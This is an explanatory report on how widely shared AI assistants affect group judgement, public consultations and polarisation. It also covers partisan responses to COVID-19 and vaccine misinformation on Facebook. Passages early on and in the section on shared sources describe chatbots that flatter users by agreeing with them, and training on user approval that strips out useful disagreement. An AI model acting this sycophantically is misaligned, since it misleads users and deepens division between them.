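Even ordinary answers may help voters. Most answers about voting in the midterm tests were correct, and Gardner reports that 17% of the chatbots' citations were to local and regional news, compared with 10.8% to national news. According to Anthropic, people ask Claude where candidates stand on an issue more often than they ask whom to vote for. Despite the errors, a voter who would otherwise have looked up nothing could end up better informed. Tests that only grade answers can't measure whether this happens, because they don't compare voters who used a chatbot with similar voters who didn't.

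The main obstacle is that people normally choose their own chatbot, whereas researchers assigned one in these experiments. The evidence suggests that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A developer who trains only on user approval will tend to remove useful disagreement, so accuracy needs to be measured separately. Researchers working on AI mediators have instead tried rewarding a model for statements that people on both sides of an issue accept.

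## What happens when many people rely on the same AI systems

An AI assistant can improve the judgement of everyone who uses it and still make the group worse at deciding. Suppose the 101 voters from the earlier example, who are each right 55% of the time and whose majority, by Condorcet's theorem, is right about 84% of the time, now share an assistant that is right 80% of the time. On any question, each voter has a 30% chance of copying its answer instead of thinking for herself. Each voter is then right 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 62.5% of the time, up from 55%, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time, down from about 84%.

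When the assistant is right, each voter has a 68.5% chance of being right, and the majority almost never fails. When it is wrong, that chance drops to 38.5%, and the majority finds the right answer about one time in a hundred. The general formula is

P = q · M(c + (1 − c)p) + (1 − q) · M((1 − c)p)

Here q is the assistant's accuracy, c is the chance that a voter copies the assistant, and p is the voter's accuracy when she doesn't. M(x) is the majority's accuracy when each voter is independently right with probability x.

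| Number of voters | Majority right, no assistant | Majority right, shared assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 62.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 77% |
| 101 | 84% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 80% |

An AI assistant helps a single person make better decisions, and it helps a committee of 11 even more. It makes the decisions of larger groups worse, because members copy the same mistakes from it, and these don't cancel out as a group grows the way independent mistakes do. Once a group using the assistant has about a hundred voters, adding more people no longer helps.

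In a very large electorate where each voter alone is right 55% of the time, the majority will be wrong whenever the AI assistant is wrong if more than about 9% of voters copy it, because the remaining voters won't cast enough correct votes to form a majority. If voters were right 70% of the time on their own, the threshold would be about 29%.

### When the assistant helps the group after all

An assistant that is accurate enough removes the problem, but the accuracy required rises with the size of the group. For 101 voters it has to be right more than about 84% of the time, and for 1,001 voters more than about 99.9%.

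Several assistants can also help. Suppose there are three, each right 80% of the time, and each voter who copies an assistant picks one at random. If the assistants' mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 voters is right about 92% of the time. If instead all three give one shared answer 77% of the time and answer independently the rest of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 83%, slightly worse than with no assistant at all.

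Checking the AI's answers helps if enough people do it. Suppose half the voters who would have copied a wrong answer notice the mistake and use their own judgement instead, and nobody rejects a right answer. The majority of 101 voters is then right 85% of the time. If all of them notice, the majority is right 97% of the time.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a machine decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right 75% of the time and the machine 78%, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right 85.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a majority of three people. On six real datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority and needed 28% to 44% less human work.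 However, the first person has to decide without seeing the machine's answer, and most people who consult a chatbot do so before they have made up their minds.

Berger and colleagues also cite research in which people's decisions were more similar to each other's than to a machine's. A machine that supplies one vote among several can therefore make a group more diverse. The problem in the example arises because the same machine supplies thirty votes.

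### Do models make the same mistakes?

People influenced each other's errors long before chatbots existed. Berger and colleagues describe how early opinions can sway later ones until a whole group settles on the wrong choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) recounts experiments from 2011 which found that just seeing other people's estimates can make a group's opinions less varied and its combined estimate less accurate. A popular AI assistant resembles the first person to speak in a group, except that everyone hears it in private.

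If competing companies' models made different mistakes, their users as a group would keep some of the benefit of independent judgment. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions that many models had already answered. They compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers anyway. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

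Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this could come from faulty answer keys, because accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Still, switching to a rival company's best model may not give a user much of a second opinion. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

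*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

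Forecasting is closer to what voters do when they judge whether a policy will work. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

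effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.77, k = 3 models count as about 1.2 independent models. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit the formula approaches as the number of such models grows.) Spiro cites lower correlations, of 0.1 to 0.3, among human forecasters. At 0.2, three people count as about 2.1 independent forecasters.

The contrast is probably too stark. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, although neither has copied the other or reasoned badly. Any uncertain event produces some correlation like this. The human figures come from a different study, whose questions may have been more or less uncertain. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. Spiro's models are also several generations old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the results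 from Kim and colleagues give no reason to expect those mistakes to be more independent.

Shared errors harm a group only if people adopt them. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A voter who knows nothing about flood defences has more reason to defer.

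Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters tended to overestimate the likelihood of the same kinds of event as the models do, presumably because the models learned from what people write. This finding is based on only five categories of question. If it holds more widely, the worked example is too optimistic, because voters who ignore the assistant would often be wrong on the same questions. The assistant would then confirm a common mistake that a neighbour who disagreed might have corrected.

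### Measuring the range of claims

People need to judge independently when they vote, but they also need a variety of facts and reasons to discuss. If a thousand residents ask the same AI system about a flood wall and all get the same three considerations, a fourth might never come up at the public meeting.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' factual claims are. They gave 27 models 200 kinds of request, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, for each of 155 topics. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims. Software then grouped claims that meant the same thing, which it tested by checking whether each implied the other. The researchers scored the variety of these groups with a measure that ecologists use for species:

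D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If four claims about a flood wall appear equally often, D is 4. If one makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, D falls to 1.8, although a patient reader could still find all four.

Models from 2025 produced a substantially wider variety of claims than those from late 2022, which contradicts the common view that models are making knowledge steadily narrower. But every system produced less variety than the first 40 pages of a Google search on the topic, a modest baseline. Models produced more varied claims when they could consult web pages before answering. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, models reflected English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language.

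A higher score for variety isn't always better, because the score counts distinct claims whether or not they are true. A model that invents facts could score well, which may partly explain why the smaller models did. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning. In its tests, leading models often gave only a few standard answers where many were valid.

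The variety of claims is a poor guide to political framing, because two articles can contain the same facts about a flood wall while one treats it as protection for families and the other as a subsidy for people who chose to live by a river. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models expressed only a small part of the range of opinions found around the world. These findings give reason to expect narrow framing too, but the rise in the variety of claims shows that such results can go out of date quickly.

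### Flooded consultations

When many people use similar assistants, institutions can also make worse collective decisions because public input becomes harder to interpret. Officials who hold a consultation can learn how strongly people feel from the number of letters, because writing one takes effort. Suppose 500 residents feel strongly about a flood wall and 4,000 have only a mild opinion. If a letter takes an evening to write, 20% of the first group and 1% of the second send one, and the council gets 140 letters, 71% of them from people who feel strongly. If an assistant can draft a letter in a minute, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second send one. The council then gets 1,500 letters, only 20% of them from people who feel strongly, although nobody's opinion has changed.

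Each assistant in this example has done what its user wanted, and done it well. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that many institutions depend on this kind of friction and that aligning each system with its user does not protect them. The letters may also resemble each other, so the council can't tell whether 1,500 people thought of the same objection or one model suggested it to all of them.

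Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 2,288 services in 12 countries for real cases of such flooding. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, demand had changed accordingly, and officials or another credible source attributed the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of these cases and more numerous in 60%. About a quarter of the cases involved channels such as consultations and freedom-of-information requests, and most of the rest involved courts and public services.

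The consultations include public comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local development plans in Britain and Japan's national energy plan. German and Japanese authorities dismissed some responses in batches, and Japan also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues judge that the strain has been moderate so far and that such measures seem to work. Throwing out similar letters in bulk reduces a council's workload, but it may also discard the opinions of real residents.

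The dataset can't show how much of any increase was due to AI, and some increases began before ChatGPT. It probably also misses cases, because officials notice a strange 50-page letter more easily than a well-written short one.

Legislators' offices report similar pressure. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a Guardian story, describes a British MP's office where a senior caseworker estimates that about half of all emails involve AI to some degree. A union says the caseload of some MPs' offices has at least doubled. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the Irish body that hears appeals over requests for environmental information no longer accepts appeals by email. One official wrote that some appeals were so long that staff were "at risk of missing something or misinterpreting it". Colleagues worried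 that accepting only web forms would exclude people less comfortable with technology.

There is less evidence from the United States. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) states that AI-generated comments are already flooding federal rulemaking, but it cites only a 2023 commentary. It suggests checking that each comment comes from a real person. This would stop comments from fake citizens, but real people could still all submit what their AI assistants wrote.

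Fake citizens are a separate problem. A 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping seems to have had many of them. The health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Nearly all of these answered the same three multiple-choice questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. A simple script could do that, although news reports blamed AI, and the researchers who described the case couldn't verify the classification. Somebody probably submitted the responses deliberately. They were also so uniform that the department could set them aside, whereas letters that AI assistants write for real residents vary in wording and have a legitimate claim to be read.

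Some officials now use AI to read the letters. Governments introduced AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, including software that analyses the sentiment of responses to British local plans. These tools make the volume manageable, but they don't let officials judge from the letters how strongly people feel, as they once could. A council that wants to know what residents think would do better to survey a random sample of them, and to read the letters for facts and arguments it has missed. Letters were never a fair sample, since they came mostly from people with free time and a talent for writing. An AI assistant can help a night-shift worker describe how her street floods, which gives the council information it would otherwise not have had.

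### A shared source as common ground

People who argue about a flood wall need some facts in common. If half the town believes the river floods every five years and the other half believes it floods every hundred, they will spend the meeting arguing about the river and never discuss whether the wall is worth the money. An accurate AI assistant that everyone consults could settle how often the river floods and leave them free to disagree about the wall.

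The jury theorem supports this if people use the assistant for evidence but still make up their own minds. Suppose the assistant gives all 101 voters better information, which raises each one's accuracy from 55% to 62.5% but leaves their mistakes independent. The majority is then right more than 99% of the time. In the first example, each voter was also right 62.5% of the time, but the majority was right only 80% of the time because some voters had adopted the assistant's conclusion.

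If an AI system gives many people the same wrong flood forecast, it can mislead all of them, even if they reason independently. Official statistics and encyclopaedias carry the same risk, but everyone can see the same page, so one critic who finds a mistake can correct it for all readers. A chatbot answers in private and may word its answers differently for each user, which makes a shared mistake harder to notice. A sycophantic chatbot can also push two neighbours' opinions further apart by agreeing with each of them.

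## Why a polarised society may fail to unite against a common threat

A shared danger gives opponents a reason to cooperate, but they don't always do so. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) asked why the COVID-19 pandemic had not united Americans as the Great Depression and the Second World War had. In their computer model, a threat can unite a mildly divided legislature but become one more partisan issue in a badly divided one.

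### A simulated legislature

The model has 100 agents representing legislators, permanently split into two parties of 50. Each agent has a position on each of ten issues, from −1 (extreme opposition) to +1 (extreme support). The starting positions are random, mostly moderate and unrelated to party, so any partisan pattern that appears later comes from how the agents influence each other.

At each step, the computer picks one agent at random and a second, from either party, to influence it. The first agent then moves either towards the second on the issues or away from it, depending on the distance D between them:

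D = β · (party distance) + (1 − β) · (issue distance)

Party distance is 0 for members of the same party and 1 for members of opposing parties. Issue distance runs from 0, for agents who agree on everything, to 1, for agents at opposite extremes on all ten issues. The weight of party is β, so agents ignore party when β is 0 and ignore the issues when β is 1.

The probability of positive influence, in which the first agent moves closer to the second, is

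P = 1 / (1 + e^(m(D − (1 − α))))

Here α is intolerance, which is the same for every agent. Attraction and repulsion are equally likely when D equals 1 − α, so at higher α, smaller differences are enough to drive agents apart. The parameter m controls how sharply attraction gives way to repulsion, and Macy and colleagues set it to 10.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and two agents have an issue distance of 0.2, close to the typical distance at the random start. If they belong to the same party, D is 0.1 and they attract each other with a probability of about 0.98. If they belong to different parties, D is 0.6 and the probability falls to about 0.27. Even if agents from different parties agreed on all ten issues, the probability would be only 0.5. With β at 0, the probability at an issue distance of 0.2 would be 0.95 for both pairs.

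Attraction and repulsion also differ in how far they move an agent. An attracted agent moves a random share of the gap, up to 1 − D, towards the other agent. A repelled agent moves a random share, up to D, of the distance to the extreme on the side away from the other agent. Suppose an agent at 0.2 on flood defences meets an opponent at −0.1, D is 0.6, and the random share is average. Attraction would move the agent to 0.14, and repulsion would move it to 0.44. Between opponents, repulsion is more likely and, in this example, four times as large. Over many steps, the members of each party move closer together and the two parties move apart, even though party membership was unrelated to opinions on the issues at the start.

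### Adding a shared threat

The threat is an eleventh issue, on which every agent starts at +1. Its weight, γ, ranges from 0, where agents ignore the threat, to 1, where they ignore everything else. As long as everyone agrees about the threat, it adds nothing to the distance between opponents and makes their other differences count for less. If γ is the weight in a simple weighted average, D shrinks to (1 − γ) times its old value. The table shows the effect for α = β = 0.5 and γ = 0.45.

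| Opponents' distance on the ten issues | Chance of attraction before the threat | Chance just after it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 85% |
| 0.65 | 4% | 61% |
| 1 | 1% | 38% |

In the first row, opponents now usually attract each other. An attracted agent moves closer to the other on every issue, so agreeing about the threat also brings them closer on the old disputes. In the last row, opponents still usually repel each other, and a repelled agent moves away on every issue, including the threat. If both agents are at +1 on the threat, the repelled one moves towards −1 because the other is at +1. The parties then disagree about an eleventh issue, which makes the next repulsion more likely.

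Macy and colleagues found that a threat with a high enough weight nearly always united the legislature, even when it was fully polarised, while a threat with a low enough weight almost never did, even if it arrived when the parties had barely begun to separate. Between these two weights, the result depended on extremism, which they measure as the average standard deviation of positions on an issue. With γ at 0.45, the chance of failure reached one half when the threat arrived at an extremism of 0.65. Two runs with identical settings could have opposite outcomes.

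A weight of 0.45 is hard to reach, since the threat must count almost as much as party and all ten other issues combined. A sudden epidemic might reach that level, but a danger that grows over decades may not.

### Why lowering the cause may not help

The model also shows hysteresis. As Macy and colleagues raised the weight of party, polarisation jumped at a critical value, and lowering the weight back to that value did not undo the jump. With intolerance at 0.1, the weight had to fall much further before the parties came together again. With intolerance at 0.3, they stayed apart even when the weight fell to zero.

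Under the formula, with α at 0.3 and β at 0, two opponents who start with an issue distance of 0.2 attract 99% of the time. If the parties have already moved to opposite extremes, so that the issue distance is 1, opponents attract only 5% of the time under the same settings. Party identity organised the disagreement, but disagreement on the issues can now sustain itself without it. Lowering intolerance after the parties have separated has the same problem.

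A policy that would have prevented polarisation may therefore fail to reverse it. Some remedies can still work, even in the model, because a threat with enough weight can reunite a fully polarised legislature when α and β are 0.5.

### How far to trust the model

*Facing Common Threats in a Polarized Environment* (DiGennaro and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a system-dynamics model, which tracks how quantities feed back on one another over time. The model combines partisan dislike with social learning, in which people who have little information of their own rely on what others think. When social learning and initial polarisation are both high in the model, a common threat deepens the existing division, even if the two groups have the same underlying preferences. The groups can reach consensus on the threat when initial polarisation is lower.

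Both models therefore predict that the effect of a threat depends on how divided people are when it arrives, but they suggest different remedies. Macy and colleagues vary tolerance and how much party matters, while DiGennaro and Yang find that less reliance on social learning can reduce polarisation on older issues. The shared prediction about threats is only modest support for the theory, because both models assume antagonism between the groups.

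The legislature model depends most on its assumption that agents can repel each other. Without repulsion, they could only ignore each other or move closer. Evidence from people is mixed, since the earlier experiments with opposing views on Twitter and Facebook gave opposite results. The model also leaves out the consequences of inaction, such as illness or lost homes, so the threat never becomes more pressing. On the other hand, it starts with everyone agreeing that the threat is serious, which makes it easier for the legislature to unite.

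Macy and colleagues write that they "make no claims about the model's predictive accuracy". They designed it for small organisations whose members all interact, and they warn that voters or partisan dislike might not behave the same way. A Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release about the work, *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization* (2021), nevertheless calls the model predictive and says it was trained on data. That description matches an earlier model, which some of the same researchers fitted to voting records from 30 Congresses.

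Other researchers came closer to a test in *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024), which estimates the three parameters of a related model from online discussions of masks and lockdowns. The calibrated model reproduces the level of polarisation on each issue. The model shows that emotions towards the two groups can divide even people who mix freely. But matching the data after calibration is easier than forecasting how people will respond to the next crisis.

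### What a feed would have to change

The simulated legislature contains no algorithm that ranks posts or answers questions. An algorithm could affect the results only by changing at least one of the model's settings. Macy and colleagues call it an open question whether changes to Facebook's News Feed could reverse polarisation.

Intolerance (α) is the parameter that algorithms could most obviously raise. If hostile posts raised α from 0.50 to 0.55, the chance of attraction between the two opponents in the first example would fall from 27% to 18%. The experiments that removed or added hostile posts on X changed feelings towards the other party by about two degrees, but nobody knows how large a change in α that represents. A feed that presented every subject as a contest between parties might also raise β, and an increase from 0.50 to 0.55 would lower the same chance to 20%. The evidence for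 this effect is weaker, because switching X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks did not change an index of partisan feeling and identity.

An algorithm could also affect the threat itself. Engagement-based ranking might lower γ by giving more space to party quarrels than to a slow danger, or raise it if the danger is frightening enough to attract clicks. False information could stop people from agreeing that the threat exists, which would weaken the response even in a society with little polarisation.

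Small changes in any of these settings have a large effect near a tipping point but hardly any far from it. No one has worked out how close a real legislature is to such a point.

*Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) includes technology directly in its model. As it becomes easier for people to find and interact with others like them, the simulated society can shift from a "fluid" state, with weak identities and mixed connections, to a "solid" one, with strong identities and uniform groups. Making such contact harder again does not readily reverse the shift. In a summary of this work, AISSR (2021), a social science institute at the University of Amsterdam, says that social media strengthen the role of identity in politics. This effect corresponds most closely to raising β.

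Showing people more of the other side in their feeds won't necessarily help them agree. *Dynamics of Affective Polarization* (2024) presents another model, in which two hostile groups can reach consensus only if they are loosely connected. It recommends that platforms instead make differences between the parties less prominent. *Affective Polarization on Small-World and Scale-Free Networks* (2026) extends this line of work to more realistic patterns of contact, which can lead to different outcomes.

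### From voters to legislators

The agents in the model are legislators, whereas most of the experiments on feeds studied ordinary users. To connect the two, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesise that polarisation spreads from the public to its representatives, who then refuse to compromise.

Some legislators reject proposals that are closer to what they want than existing policy. For example, one who wants a four-metre flood wall might vote against a two-metre wall even though the alternative is no wall. Harbridge (2014) reports that more than a quarter of the American state legislators surveyed would vote against such a proposal. Those who feared that voters would punish them for compromising were among the most likely to reject it.

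*Rejecting Compromise* (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) examines legislators' fear that voters will punish them for compromising. State legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish them were 21% less likely to vote for a given compromise. Legislators mostly feared voters in primaries, the elections in which a party chooses its candidates. But in survey experiments, most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded compromise. The exceptions were primary voters from the legislator's own party who opposed the particular deal.

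A feed could widen this gap between what voters want and what legislators fear without changing any voter's opinion. A legislator who judges her supporters by the small minority who write most political posts could easily overestimate how many would punish her. This is a plausible link between algorithms and gridlock, but the surveys don't show where legislators' fears come from.

Politicians can also influence voters. Macy and colleagues cite research showing that politicians have moved further apart on issues than voters have, while polarisation among voters consists mainly of dislike. If politicians polarise for their own reasons and voters follow them, making voters' feeds less divisive may do little to reduce polarisation in the legislature.

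### Polarisation and gridlock

A measure of gridlock has to account for what a legislature failed to do as well as what it did. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder, 2014) draws its list of issues from unsigned editorials in the New York Times. An issue counts as salient if the newspaper ran at least four editorials about it during a two-year Congress. The gridlock score is the share of salient issues on which Congress and the president had taken no action by the end of that Congress.

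Binder's score rose between 1947 and 2012, reaching 71% in 2011–12. Congress struggled more when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. The 71% probably understates the problem, because Binder counted stopgaps as successes, including a two-year highway law in place of the usual longer one.

If each Congress has a 40% chance of leaving an issue unresolved, the average when one party controlled the government, the issue takes roughly 1.7 Congresses to resolve on average, or a little over three years. If the chance is 71%, it takes almost seven years. Real issues differ in difficulty, so Congress would resolve some at once and others only after decades.

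This evidence links polarisation to gridlock better than it links feeds to either. The analysis covers only 33 Congresses, and much else changed over those 65 years. The Congress of 1999–2000, before Facebook existed, was as deadlocked as that of 2011–12. Split control of the two chambers is another explanation for gridlock. Congresses with split control enacted 27% fewer laws than those under unified control, according to research cited by PolitiFact. Unified control doesn't guarantee action either. WKBW's *Congress wrapped* reports that in 2025 a Republican Congress and president presided over a 43-day government shutdown, the longest in American history.

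Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, dispute the view that Congress is paralysed. Congress passes fewer laws than it did in the mid-twentieth century, but they are longer, and their total page count reached record highs in 2019–20 and 2021–22. Over the past 50 years, the average law has passed with 77 votes in the 100-member Senate, and this average changed little as the parties moved apart. Of the priorities that majority parties enacted between 1985 and 2024, only 14% passed without significant support from the minority party.

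These figures show that polarised parties can still cooperate, but the figures mostly describe laws that passed. Of the 312 priorities that Curry and Lee tracked, 152 became law and slightly more than half failed. Where a minority can block most bills, the ones that pass will tend to have broad support, however many others fail. Page counts also don't show whether a law passed in time.

### Crises that brought rivals together

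Congress acted on all eight of the salient issues that arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it moved quickly to rescue banks in 2008. But Binder found that the Congress of 2001 still deadlocked on just under half of the other 27 salient issues it faced. The parties cooperated on the threat while continuing to fight about other issues, whereas in the simulated legislature a threat that unites the agents also settles their older disputes.

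They can do this partly because legislators, unlike the agents, can bargain. In March 2020, Republicans proposed a $1 trillion package of pandemic relief that Democrats called inadequate. As Curry and Lee recount, the parties combined their priorities, and the $2.2 trillion CARES Act passed the same month. Neither side had to adopt the other's opinions. The next large package did not pass until December. The parties agreed on its size fairly quickly but deadlocked over aid to state governments, which Democrats wanted, and protection from pandemic lawsuits, which Republicans wanted. They passed the package by leaving out both provisions.

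Canada's parties agreed more broadly about the pandemic. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) studied how the country's politicians and public responded in its first weeks. According to the McGill Reporter's *COVID-19 pandemic uniting Canadians like no other event in decades*, Canadians of different parties agreed on how serious the threat was and what to do about it. Bridgman said that the public tends to polarise on prominent issues unless political leaders agree. Partisan dislike had been growing in Canada too, though more slowly than in the United States, so a somewhat polarised society can evidently still unite against a threat.

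Climate change has not produced a comparable agreement in Congress. Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022 without Republican support, and in 2025 Republicans passed a law to end or phase out many of them. Curry and Lee point out that businesses and households had already committed billions of dollars, counting on the credits.

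## Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic and climate change

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study how a divided society responds to a shared threat while the threat is still growing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think present-day AI could worsen dangers that include pandemics and climate change. Supporting that claim requires evidence that people responded along party lines, that what they read online contributed to this, and that algorithms added something to what they would have read anyway. None of these follows from the others. For example, a president's televised speech can divide a country without the internet, and a false rumour can spread through emails that no software ranks.

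### How far Americans split along party lines

*Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* (Soria, Dorélien and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed surveys from the first 13 months of the pandemic to compare how Republicans and Democrats behaved. The last column of the table shows the gap that remained between them after controlling for age, race, education, household size, local mask rules and other differences.

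| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per day | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 1.1 more |
| Wore a mask, among people with contacts | 54.8% | 53.8% | 65.6% | 7.5 points lower |
| Vaccinated by May 2021 | 57.1% | 60.7% | 74.0% | 16 points lower |

The vaccination gap hardly shrank after the adjustment, so age, education and place of residence explain little of it. The size of the mask gap depends on how the question is asked. In a July 2020 poll cited in *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy*, 86% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said they wore a mask every time they left home and might be near others. The gap in that poll was 38 points, compared with 11 in the table. Perhaps people's answers about what they always do also reflect what they think their side ought to do.

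*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* found that Democrats were keeping their distance and worrying more than Republicans in the early stages of the pandemic. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined smartphone location data with 13,334 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021. They found that the gap in behaviour persisted throughout those ten months, even among people at higher risk of dying from COVID-19. This is at least consistent with the model in which a threat becomes one more partisan issue.

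The partisan split also put careful people at risk. Soria and colleagues simulated an outbreak of a hypothetical respiratory disease, using only the measured differences between the parties in contacts and mask use. Simulated Republicans had 15% more infections over a year than simulated Democrats. If everyone had behaved like the most cautious party, deaths would have fallen by 25% among Republicans. They would also have fallen by 12% among Democrats, because the people they met would have been less likely to infect them.

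Death records also show a partisan gap, but only from the spring of 2021. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) examined 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between March 2020 and December 2021 to measure excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal times. Excess deaths rose by similar amounts among Republicans and Democrats in the first pandemic winter. After April 2021, when all adults could get a vaccine, the Republican rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than the Democratic rate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). In relative terms, it was 43% higher. These figures imply that deaths were roughly 18% above normal among Democrats and 26% among Republicans.

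The timing suggests that vaccination explains the gap better than masks or distancing do, and the gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates. But the records did not include individual causes of death, and most of the gap came from Ohio, as Michigan Public (2023) reports. Because the two states differ so much, they can't be treated as representative of the country.

Some of the difference in death rates between liberals and conservatives is unrelated to COVID-19. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed a cohort of Americans born mostly between 1976 and 1982. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2% of those who called themselves very liberal died of internal causes such as heart disease and cancer, compared with about 1.3% of those who called themselves very conservative, a gap that COVID-19 alone does not account for. About half of the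 earlier divergence in health arose because people switched sides, with less healthy people becoming conservative. Such switching doesn't easily explain a gap in excess deaths that opened within months, but it does mean that not every partisan difference in mortality can be attributed to partisan beliefs about the pandemic.

### What false and misleading posts did to vaccination

A randomised trial provides the clearest evidence that online falsehoods can make people less willing to be vaccinated. In *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) showed people in Britain and the United States either recent misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines or factual information. Among those who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, misinformation, compared with factual information, lowered that intention by 6.2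 percentage points in Britain (95% interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Misinformation that sounded scientific was linked to larger declines.

The trial took place in September 2020, before anyone could book a vaccination appointment, and people may change their stated intentions after talking to a doctor. The trial also ensured that people saw the false posts, whereas the harm on a real platform depends on how many people come across them.

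Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined these two quantities. Their approach amounts to the following sum:

I = (1/N) · Σⱼ vⱼ · eⱼ

Here I is the average change in vaccination intentions per user, N is the number of users, vⱼ is the number of views that link j received, and eⱼ is the change in intentions that one view causes. Facebook supplied the view counts, and the researchers estimated the effects in three steps, which VaccineNation describes:

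1. They showed 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 false items that fact-checkers had debunked. One false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average.
2. They repeated the test on 10,122 people with 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. What consistently predicted an article's effect was how strongly its headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Once they accounted for this, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.
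3. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion total views (0.3%), or about 0.037 views for each of 233 million American users. At 1.5 percentage points per view, these links would have lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times as much impact, about 2.3 points per user.

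A mainstream news outlet ran a headline saying that a doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine. The headline received 54.9 million views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by only 1 point, this story did about four times as much damage as all the flagged falsehoods combined.

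A filter for false statements would not have caught the story. But fact-checking was still useful. Flagged posts had a small audience partly because Facebook ranked them lower.

The 2.3-point estimate depends on several assumptions. A person who is paid to look at a headline in a survey may react more strongly than one who scrolls past it, and simple multiplication assumes that the tenth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first. Many users would also have heard about the doctor's death elsewhere, so hiding the link would not have kept the news from them. Other choices make the estimate too low, such as using data that cover only links and not photos, videos or plain text posts. The assumption that the effect is similar across people has some support, since in the first experiment it did not vary significantly with age, party or earlier intentions.

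MIT Sloan also reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen such content. A drop of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users would be about 5.4 million people, so the estimate of 3 million already allows for many who changed their minds or never acted on their doubts. It is still the least certain number in the study because the experiments measured intentions rather than actual vaccinations.

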